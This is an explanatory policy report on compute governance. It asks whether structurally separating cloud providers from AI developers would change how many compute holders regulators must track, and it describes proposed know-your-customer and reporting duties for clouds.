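# Does separating cloud computing from AI development make compute-based oversight harder?

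## Compute oversight and the proposals to separate clouds from AI developers

Compute oversight, or compute governance, is the supervision of artificial intelligence through the computing power ("compute") it needs. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Training one of the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of these chips, and few firms own that many. A government that knows which firms own the chips and who is using them therefore knows a good deal about who is building advanced AI.

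A debate in competition policy concerns some of the same firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing, which is computing power rented out over the internet. They also develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do. Several American policy groups want the law to forbid that combination. Such a rule, called structural separation, bars a firm from owning two stages of the same supply chain, in this case cloud computing and model development.

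Together, the two debates raise two questions. Would separating clouds from AI developers increase the number of firms that a regulator has to watch and that inspectors under an international treaty would have to check? And would a neutral cloud provider, meaning one with no model of its own and no ownership stake in a customer that develops models, identify and report its customers more impartially than today's providers do?

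### Chips, clusters and training runs

In this literature, an AI chip is a high-end, data-centre-grade processor for AI work. A cluster is any set of chips that works as a single system. Builders usually put the whole cluster in one place, because moving data between distant chips takes time and money. A data centre is the industrial building that houses the cluster, with its power supply and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest statement of the case for compute oversight, gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud arm had announced. A server with eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's servers need more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking or cooling.

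A training run, in which a model learns from a large body of data, uses more compute than any other part of making the model. Researchers measure this compute by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. For notable models, that total has doubled about every six months since 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference. Each answer uses little compute, but inference takes up most of the world's AI compute in total. A training run is hard to hide, but a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and anyone who obtains the model's files can make another copy. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot reliably find every running copy of a dangerous model, so they need rules on development as well as rules on use.

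A compute holder is a firm or public body with enough chips to train or run a frontier model. Some holders are cloud providers, which rent their chips to customers. Others keep their chips for internal use, as Meta does with the AI data centres it builds for itself. The largest owners of data centres (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are called hyperscalers, though writers on competition often use that word only for the three biggest clouds. A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. An integrated firm, such as Google, is both a frontier developer and a compute holder.

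### Why governments can oversee compute

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute, and argue that no other input to AI has all four to the same degree.

AI supercomputers are detectable because they are big. In early 2024, a leading one drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American households. It sat in a building the size of several football fields, which could cost billions of dollars and needed permits and an allocation of power. An owner could conceivably hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. A more serious gap is that satellite images of a data centre reveal nothing about the models inside it. To provide that information, the owner has to monitor how people use the machines, distinguish AI work from the other work that most data centres also host,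 and report what it finds.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network or power supply. While one customer is using a chip, another cannot. Data and algorithms are harder to control because people can easily copy and share a published paper or leaked file, and nobody can then retrieve every copy.

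The third property, quantifiability, is the simplest. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, whereas nobody can measure a team's research talent this way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, relied on this property by requiring companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations and of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at exactly that speed needs 10⁶ seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations (longer in practice, since chips rarely reach their rated speed). An official who knows which chips are in a building can therefore calculate the largest training run they could complete in a given time.

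The last property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data centre GPU design. A few large providers dominated cloud services, at the end of the chain.

Concentration differs from the other three properties, which do not depend on how many firms own chips. A chip is just as large, as easy to unplug and as easy to count whether five firms own such chips or five thousand. The number of owners does affect how much work it takes to use those facts. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that concentration strengthens detectability and excludability, because very few companies can make the design tools, manufacturing machines or data centres that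 advanced AI requires.

At the early stages of the supply chain, a government can mainly influence where chips go, and American export controls work at that level. A chip's manufacturer ordinarily cannot see what the chip computes after the sale. The compute holder is better placed to know, or at least to know who is renting. A regulator can question the holder, and the holder can refuse or cut off a customer. Each additional holder means another set of records to obtain and check, and another firm that may make mistakes or conceal something. It also gives a customer turned away by one cloud another place to try. The number of holders therefore matters for oversight, which makes a law that changes who owns clouds relevant even to people with no view on competition policy.

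Compute-based oversight has limits, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires, and some specialised models never needed much. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which outdid human experts at predicting protein shapes with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. They expect oversight to remain effective for the most capable models as long as extra compute keeps improving performance, since few actors will then be able to build them.

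Having only a small number of holders also has drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. They also note that competition authorities have been exploring ways to bring more competition to these markets, and that changes in the supply chain could affect how governable compute is. They do not develop this point, but the separation proposals would make such a change at the cloud end of the chain.

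### What the proposals would forbid

Structural separation is an old tool in American law. Congress used it in 1906 against railroads that owned coal mines, and in 1956 to stop the owners of banks from owning other kinds of financial firm. It cuts a company along the supply chain, so that the cloud goes to one owner and the model business to another. A horizontal break-up is a different operation, which divides one business into several that do the same thing. If Amazon sold its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services, as a whole, the world would have as many clouds the day after the sale as the day before. If a court cut Amazon Web Services into three competing clouds, there would be two more. The proposals below ask for separation of the first kind. (A milder measure, functional separation, would leave both businesses with one owner and require separate management, information and accounts.)

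A policy brief from Vanderbilt University (2023) recommended structural separations as one of several antimonopoly tools for AI, along with nondiscrimination rules and publicly owned cloud computing. The most detailed separation proposal for the cloud is in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint for federal legislation from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at the same university. It includes a sample bill, so readers can check what the rule would do.

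Ramzanali's proposal separates businesses using the cloud industry's own categories. Infrastructure as a service is the rental of processing, storage and networking. Platform as a service adds tools for customers to build and run their own programs. Software as a service is a finished program, such as web-based email. Section 101 of the sample bill would bar a firm that offers infrastructure or platform services from owning, controlling or having a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software as a service. The ban would begin twelve months after the law passed. Separated companies could not share directors or staff. A cloud provider could still use AI to improve its own operations if it did not offer that AI to customers.

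The draft would apply widely because of two definitions. A beneficial interest means access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions, so a minority stake can qualify. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the time Ramzanali wrote, and Microsoft nearly $14 billion in OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, had found that such partnerships involved sharing information, and the draft would probably cover them. Anyone with a beneficial interest in a cloud also counts as a cloud provider, so OpenAI, which Ramzanali names as an investor in the specialised AI cloud CoreWeave, might have to give up that stake. The draft sets no minimum size, so a newcomer renting out one small data centre would face the same ban as Amazon.

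However, the draft excludes what Ramzanali calls fully private clouds, where a company runs its own work on its own infrastructure. He excludes them because companies of every size still keep some computers on their premises, and he sees no market distortion there to correct. He concedes that this leaves some vertical integration in place, and gives Meta's data centres as an example. A frontier developer could therefore own as many chips as it could afford, so long as it rented none of them out. Under the draft's wording, a developer that sold its spare capacity as a cloud service would become a cloud provider and fall under the ban. Ramzanali does not provide a rule for dividing up data centres that now serve both a company's own models and its paying customers.

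The bill is not meant to oversee AI development. Another section would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but would remove the reporting of large training runs from the pending federal rule on such verification. In a later essay, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, Winter 2026), Ramzanali put the separation proposal more simply, writing that Congress should require Amazon, Microsoft and Google to divest their cloud businesses.

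The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, offers several policy options rather than a single bill. The options in its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* range from banning cloud companies from the market for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other AI products build) to limiting who may own power companies. They are part of a larger toolkit that, according to its introduction, is primarily meant to stop, slow and restrict the building of data centres in American states and towns. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), in *Introducing "The Data Centers Are Coming"*, asks for a three-way split between cloud infrastructure, model development and the applications people use.

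Whether a developer may keep data centres for its own use directly affects oversight, because a firm that trains on its own chips has no outside cloud provider to report it. Only Ramzanali specifies whether developers may keep them.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Data centres for a developer's own use |
|---|---|---|
| Ramzanali | Owning both a cloud and a business in AI models, AI applications or software as a service | Allowed |
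| AI Now Institute, ban on cloud companies | Cloud companies taking part in the foundation-model market | Left open |
| AI Now Institute, divestiture | Big Tech firms keeping their cloud businesses | Left open |
| AI Now Institute, limits on model companies | Foundation-model companies taking part in other AI-related markets | Left open; depends on whether computing for oneself counts as a market |
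| AI Now Institute, limits on chip designers | Chip designers investing in AI developers | Left open; the variant concerns investments only |
| AI Now Institute, limits on infrastructure | Big Tech firms owning energy companies and data centres | Apparently forbidden to Big Tech; left open for other developers |
| ILSR | Owning more than one of cloud infrastructure, model development and applications | Left open in the wording of the recommendation |

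AI Now's infrastructure variant could bar Big Tech firms from owning data centres at all, or only from owning them together with energy companies. On the first reading, it is the only proposal here that would take chips away from integrated firms such as Google and Meta even when they rent nothing out.

### The economic case and the reply to it

Ramzanali mainly argues that cloud companies have conflicts of interest. Three companies take about two-thirds of cloud revenue, and when an AI start-up rents from one of them, its supplier may also be its investor, customer and competitor. Such a supplier has reason to favour its own products and partners. His best evidence comes from an FTC inquiry into partnerships between clouds and AI developers. It found that clouds gave better prices to business partners, especially model companies they had invested in. It also found a single case in which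 a cloud had put a start-up behind a large AI partner in the queue for scarce chips. Ramzanali also cites long-standing complaints that Amazon's cloud copies its customers' products, but these are only complaints. The evidence that the market is concentrated is much stronger than the evidence on how often clouds abuse their position.

Ramzanali adds that profits from the cloud let the parent companies steer the AI market. Amazon's cloud brings in roughly 60% of its operating income. He takes six general justifications for separation, including system resilience and ease of administration, from Lina Khan, the legal scholar who later chaired the FTC. Ease of administration helps explain why reformers want more than a rule against discrimination, which he also proposes, because an official can check who owns a company more easily than whether it treated a thousand customers alike. Ramzanali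 also argues that shareholders might gain, since investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts.

Critics answer that the ban would shut out the companies best able to compete. ACT | The App Association, a trade association of app developers, argues that small firms cannot make the investment that foundation models require, and are better off when large firms make it and sell them the result. It compares the idea to barring established carmakers from the self-driving car market because they already own factories. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, judge that the big clouds' influence on AI competition has so far been positive on balance, because it lowered barriers to entry for developers, and that vertical integration can bring efficiencies and lower prices. They want authorities to act case by case on well-evidenced problems.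 They also concede that the big clouds seem to be winning an even larger share of business from AI developers than from cloud customers in general, and that customers may yet become locked in. Their paper had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, and from the French and Belgian telecoms regulators, though they write in a personal capacity.

The investment objection is stronger against some versions of separation than others. Under Ramzanali's draft, Google could sell its cloud and keep building data centres for its own model, Gemini. It would lose the cloud's profits and could no longer move chips between its own work and its customers'. Under the strictest reading of AI Now's proposals, Google would have to rent every chip it used.

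## Who holds frontier compute, and how to count them

Judging whether separation would multiply the firms that a regulator has to watch requires a count of those firms today. The count depends on which kind of company is included, because a single data centre often has one company that owns the building, another that owns the chips and a third that uses the chips. A register could list any of the three.

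### Five units of counting

The owner of the chips is the company that bought them and decides who may use them. The operator of the site runs the building, including its power, cooling and security, and can let an inspector in or switch the machines off. The user of the compute chooses what the chips calculate, so it knows best which model is in training. A legal entity is a separately registered company. Laws impose duties on legal entities, and one corporate group may contain many. A physical site is a building or campus that a satellite can photograph and an inspector can visit.

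At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the answer depends on which of these units is used. OpenAI uses the campus but owns none of it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips. Crusoe, a data centre developer, and Blue Owl, an investment firm, own all or part of the site.

| Unit | Count at Abilene |
|---|---|
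| Owner of the chips | One: Oracle |
| Operator of the site | One or more: Oracle rents out the computing, but other companies own the building |
| User of the compute | One: OpenAI |
| Legal entity | At least four: Oracle, Crusoe, Blue Owl and OpenAI |
| Physical site | One campus |

A register of chip owners would include Oracle but not OpenAI, which decides what the chips train. Registering only users would miss the company that could cut off OpenAI's access to the chips. Registering every legal entity involved would create at least four entries for the same machines.

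The number of legal entities is also the easiest to change. Investors often pay for a data centre through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (a company that exists to hold one asset). Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of two large data centres that Elon Musk's AI company xAI built near Memphis, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI credits such sites to the technology company that controls them and warns readers not to treat its figures as a record of financial assets.

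The roles are divided differently at an Ohio campus that OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease for twenty years. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy will own and operate the campus. Nvidia is financially backing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. Deutscher does not say who will own the chips. If OpenAI buys them, it will hold the compute itself in SB Energy's building, with no cloud provider in between. If a cloud company buys them, the arrangement will resemble the one at Abilene.

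Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia chips by "owner/operator" and does not count them again under tenants. Epoch keeps separate datasets for owners and users. Adding the two together would double-count some chips, such as Amazon's chips at a site that Anthropic uses.

### Who owns the chips

Because chips vary in speed, Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and every other chip counts in proportion to its rating. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Google's TPUv7, the newest of its in-house AI chips in the data, counts as about 2.3. The conversion leaves out memory, data-transfer speed and software quality, so Epoch AI considers it approximate, and most accurate for training.

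The ownership estimates mostly rest on sales figures. Epoch first uses revenue and typical prices to estimate how many chips each manufacturer sold. It then divides Nvidia's chips among buyers. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch checks those estimates against the companies' capital spending. It assigns all of Google's TPUs to Google, all of Amazon's chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's to Chinese companies as a group.

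On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Elsewhere, it puts their share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60%, so the rise is more certain than the exact share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

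The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that customers other than the five hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026, and the hyperscalers' share of its data centre revenue fell to slightly over half.

The dataset also has gaps. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though these are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. It generally records a chip when the manufacturer books the sale, which may be weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Smuggling is a bigger problem for oversight, and nobody has published a list of who holds the smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian clouds.

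### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their compute in 2025, so they barely appear in a list of compute owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) instead estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
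|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet and an estimate of the lab's share |
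| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and analysis of its data centres |

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same result. The figure for Anthropic depends on a rival's memo to investors. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned and estimates that about 3.4 million were running, after allowing for chips still waiting for installation. Google's finance chief has said that about half of this capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half (mostly businesses using Google's Gemini models) and 57% of the rest, which gives 46% of the whole, or about 1.6 million. These two guesses affect the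 result most and are the weakest part of the calculation. For Meta, Epoch calls its assumption about the lab's share "vibe-sy".

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the time, depending on how long installation takes, so the five used roughly two-fifths to half. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) likewise concluded that they probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to models for images, biology and robotics, and to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

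Epoch has no equally complete estimate for late 2026, but several large changes are known. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of the year, two and a half times the estimate for the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. The order of the developers in the table may therefore have changed.

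### The main firms in late 2026

The next table shows what each company does. The ownership figures date from the end of 2025, while the other columns describe late 2026 as far as public evidence allows.

| Company | Rents compute to others | Uses its own chips | Develops frontier models | Chips owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 5 million |
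| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Has a lab, but a less advanced one | One of the four largest owners |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Has a lab, but a less advanced one | One of the four largest owners |
| Meta | No cloud division, but may start selling capacity | Yes | Yes | About 2.3 million |
| Oracle | Yes, its chips' main use | Some | No | Bought just over 500,000 in the first nine months of 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Yes | No | No | About 850,000 |
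| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes | Yes | About 550,000 |
| OpenAI | No | Mostly rents, but moving into its own sites | Yes | Very few |
| Anthropic | No | Mostly rents, but acquiring chips it controls | Yes | Very few |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei | Yes | Yes | Near the frontier | Part of about 1 million for all Chinese companies |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes, number unknown | Near the frontier | Part of the same 1 million |

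Excluding the Chinese companies, seven of these firms owned large numbers of chips at the end of 2025, and five were frontier developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX were both, so the two groups together included nine companies. Counting the labs at Microsoft and Amazon as well raises the number of frontier developers to seven, but the total stays at nine because both companies are already counted as chip owners.

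Epoch does not estimate how many chips each Chinese company owns. Such estimates would miss the chips that some of these companies also rent abroad. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a customer of Oracle's cloud.

The companies also rent from one another. Meta has signed contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds (newer, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) and rents them out to its own customers. A regulator who wants to know who is training a model on those chips has to ask Microsoft, even though Microsoft neither owns the chips nor trains the model.

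### Developers move into data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to control more of their own compute. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion programme with the data centre company Fluidstack to build sites in Texas and New York to its own requirements. By early 2026 it had also ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design them. Epoch expected about 600,000 of these chips to arrive in 2026. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Google Cloud (2026) announced a further expansion from 2027, with some of Anthropic's TPUs coming through Google's cloud and others through Broadcom.

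It is less clear that Anthropic will own the compute it controls. In April 2026, Epoch expected it to buy the TPUs directly. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic has five-year equipment leases for TPUs, so another firm may hold the legal title. The buildings often belong to others too. In June, San Diego Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* described plans for Anthropic to lease and operate data centres, perhaps with financial support from Google. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the investment firms Macquarie and GIC would own and pay for a group of new American sites, with Anthropic as the tenant.

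By November the programme was called Anthropic Direct. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper article based on *Financial Times* reporting, describes it as chips that Anthropic controls in data centres that meet the company's specifications. The developer Hut 8 is supplying one of these data centres, in Louisiana, which should provide about 245 megawatts from 2027. The programme accounts for a significant part of more than $900 billion in infrastructure commitments that run to 2045. It is meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on expensive capacity from Google, Amazon and especially SpaceX.

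OpenAI is going the same way, although the evidence on ownership is thinner. Besides the Ohio lease, it is spending $30 billion on a 3.2-gigawatt data centre in Georgia (Collins, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, July 2026). *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* (Shapero) quotes a November press release in which the company referred to "the campuses we own and operate" but did not say who owns the chips inside.

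SpaceX has moved in the opposite direction. It kept Colossus for its own models until May 2026 and now rents much of it to competitors. Under Ramzanali's draft bill, SpaceX would have counted as a private user of compute in April and as a cloud provider a month later. A regulator's list of cloud providers can therefore go out of date even if no one builds or sells a data centre.

### From total compute to frontier-capable clusters

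A company's share of the world's compute does not show how many of its clusters could train a frontier model. The largest training runs need one large cluster, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* explains that inference can run on many smaller ones in different places. A company's total includes both kinds of cluster, as well as chips that do other work.

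At the end of 2025, SpaceX was a frontier AI developer with less than 3% of the world's compute. Meta owned about four times as much compute, but roughly half of its running chips were probably used to recommend posts and advertisements, while nearly all of SpaceX's were in two campuses that served its AI lab.

An even smaller share can matter. In 2024, xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100 chips rented from Oracle, equal to about 0.1% of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A cluster that size no longer puts its owner at the frontier, but it could still train a model like Grok 2. We therefore can't tell from the hyperscalers' 71% share whether the remaining 29% contains a handful of such clusters or more than a hundred.

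Companies other than the five hyperscalers owned about 5.8 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, SpaceX and the Chinese companies accounted for about 2.4 million of those, and Tesla had disclosed another 120,000. That leaves about 3.3 million, and Epoch has no full breakdown of who owns them. Dividing 3.3 million by a size threshold gives a rough upper limit on how many other companies could reach that threshold.

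| Threshold per company (H100-equivalents) | Named companies above it, outside China | Most others that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4, or 5 with Oracle | Probably none, since CoreWeave is likely the sixth-largest owner |
| 500,000 | 7 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 33 |
| 50,000 | 8 | 66 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 165 |

The numbers in the last column are upper limits, which would be reached only if every remaining owner held exactly the threshold amount. Some of the 3.3 million are also probably smuggled chips in China. The true numbers are likely to be much lower, at least for the higher thresholds. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those fifteen own fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each on average, and at most eight of them can have 100,000, though all fifteen could have 20,000. Lowering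 the threshold from 100,000 to 20,000 could therefore bring in a large part of the neocloud industry.

A threshold applied to each site can also miss a company whose chips are spread across many sites. The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in President Biden's revoked order equals about 50,000 chips at the H100's 8-bit rating. The Abilene campus has roughly 860 H100-equivalents per megawatt of power drawn by its computing equipment, so at that ratio a cluster at the threshold would need about 58 megawatts. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking for existing sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts to use while waiting for larger ones. Each could hold roughly 17,000 to 26,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the threshold. Ten of them could hold more than 200,000 in total without triggering a rule applied to each site separately.

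That may be acceptable if the rule covers only training, since developers want these small sites mainly for inference. But it would be a serious gap in a rule meant to show how many copies of a model a company can run.

A fixed threshold will also cover more companies each year. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A company that started that year with 20,000 H100-equivalents and grew at the same rate would have ended it with 60,000, crossing a threshold of 50,000 without moving closer to the frontier. A regulator who wants to follow only the leading developers therefore has to keep raising the threshold. But a regulator worried about a particular dangerous capability has reason to lower it as algorithms improve, which would lengthen the list of holders even if no company were broken up.

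## What know-your-customer and reporting duties ask of a cloud

With a list of compute holders, a regulator knows whom to ask about large AI projects, but not who is renting the chips or what they are doing with them. Several proposals would get that information from cloud providers. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider to identify a customer and its owners before and while serving it. A reporting duty requires the provider to tell an authority about specified clusters, customers or training runs. Both ideas come from banking, where they are used to detect money laundering.

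*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme for the United States that would apply only above a compute threshold. The threshold would initially be set near the amount used to train GPT-4, a run estimated to cost $50 million. Few customers spend that much, so a cloud provider could examine each of them closely and leave everyone else alone.

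Heim, Fist and colleagues extended the idea to four possible roles for cloud providers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They treat reporting as separate from these roles because a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it.

| Role | What the cloud does | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues judged it in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and attack | Good against opportunistic attackers, inadequate against state-backed hackers |
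| Record keeper | Keeps information on customers and their use of compute | High; clouds already do much of this for billing |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are, how much compute they use and for what | Likely for identity, quantity and broad type of work; not possible for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends access for customers who break the rules | High for a whole account, not yet possible for a single model |

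### From the identity check to the cut-off

A cloud provider first has to find out who is renting. Egan and Heim's list includes the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, and tax number or other unique identifier. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would check the answers against government registries, ask what the compute is for, and look into any company the customer sublets it to. Microsoft's dealings with neoclouds show that subletting is common enough to matter.

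Clouds already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but customers can falsify much of this. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people behind a company. This would be too expensive to do for every cloud account, but it is affordable for customers who want tens of thousands of chips, and they usually have to negotiate with the cloud's sales staff anyway.

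Next, the cloud estimates how much compute the customer is using. Clouds bill by the chip-hour, so they have to convert a threshold expressed in operations:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation, meaning that each chip achieves 34% of its peak speed in practice. They do not give the peak speed they used, but their numbers imply about 630 trillion operations per second for each chip. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the chips provide 4.67 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, and dividing 10²⁶ by 34% of that gives the peak speed.

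That is a cautious figure, less than a third of the H100's 8-bit rating. At the full 8-bit rating and the same utilisation, about 19,000 chips would be enough. At the 16-bit rating, which is half as high, it would take about 38,000. A rule has to specify which rating counts, or two clouds with identical customers could reach different conclusions about whether to report them.

The 60,000 chips in the example would use about 130 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, which a customer using its chips steadily would reach on days 45 and 72. If the cloud had not completed its checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would have to end the customer's access.

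A cloud provider that knows only what it has rented out can calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. The chips in the example could perform 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, almost three times the number they actually performed. Measurements from the chips, their power draw and the traffic between servers bring the estimate closer to real use. Even an accurate total overstates the size of the final training run, because developers also use rented chips for experiments. According to Egan and Heim, total use can be two to four times the compute of the final run. A customer who has used 10²⁶ operations at one cloud may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that.

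The cloud provider then tries to classify the work. A large training run tends to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic patterns of traffic between servers and little external traffic. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of information to make their services run better. In research on more than 3,000 workloads, classifiers identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model was running.

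The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cloud would have. Most alarms could also be false if reportable training runs are rare. Suppose 10 of a cloud's 1,000 large workloads are reportable, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of both reportable and non-reportable workloads. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other workloads, so five out of six alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues recommend starting with the amount of hardware a customer has requested, which is very hard to disguise. The cloud provider would then ask the customer to declare what the hardware is for, compare the declaration with the measurements, and investigate when they disagree.

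None of this shows what a model has learned or what data went into it. Cloud providers normally promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware prevents them from looking. The same hardware might one day let a customer prove a fact, such as whether it ran a required safety test, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this in commercial use.

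The most detailed American text on record keeping is the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule for clouds that the department proposed that January. It would have required a cloud to record what evidence a customer gave, how the cloud checked it, and how it resolved any discrepancy, and to keep those records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Such records are most useful after an incident, when investigators want to know who trained a model and where.

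If a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, the same proposal would have required the cloud to report the training run and the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. The duty would have applied only if the cloud knew about such a transaction, but the Department of Commerce defined knowledge to include awareness that one was highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts.

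Finally, a cloud may have to restrict a customer's access. This is technically easy, since clouds suspend accounts all the time, but harder legally. Under the January proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could have ordered clouds to refuse or limit accounts for foreign persons who had a pattern of malicious cyber activity or were in countries where such activity was common. Clouds would have had at least 180 days to comply, twice the length of the training run in the example. Heim and colleagues point out that the proposal gave nobody explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model because someone might misuse it later.

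### Two American proposals from 2024

The January proposal would have applied to American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, including resellers but not foreign subsidiaries of American clouds. These providers would have had to collect basic information from every customer to find out who was foreign, then verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners only. American resellers could have adopted the identity programme of the cloud that supplied them. A cloud would also have had to make its foreign resellers run identity programmes, and drop any reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that it had failed to do so.

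The Department of Commerce could only narrow the number of firms the proposed rule would affect to between 25 and 1,837. The lower figure counts a core group of cloud providers. The upper figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, though the department acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell cloud computing.

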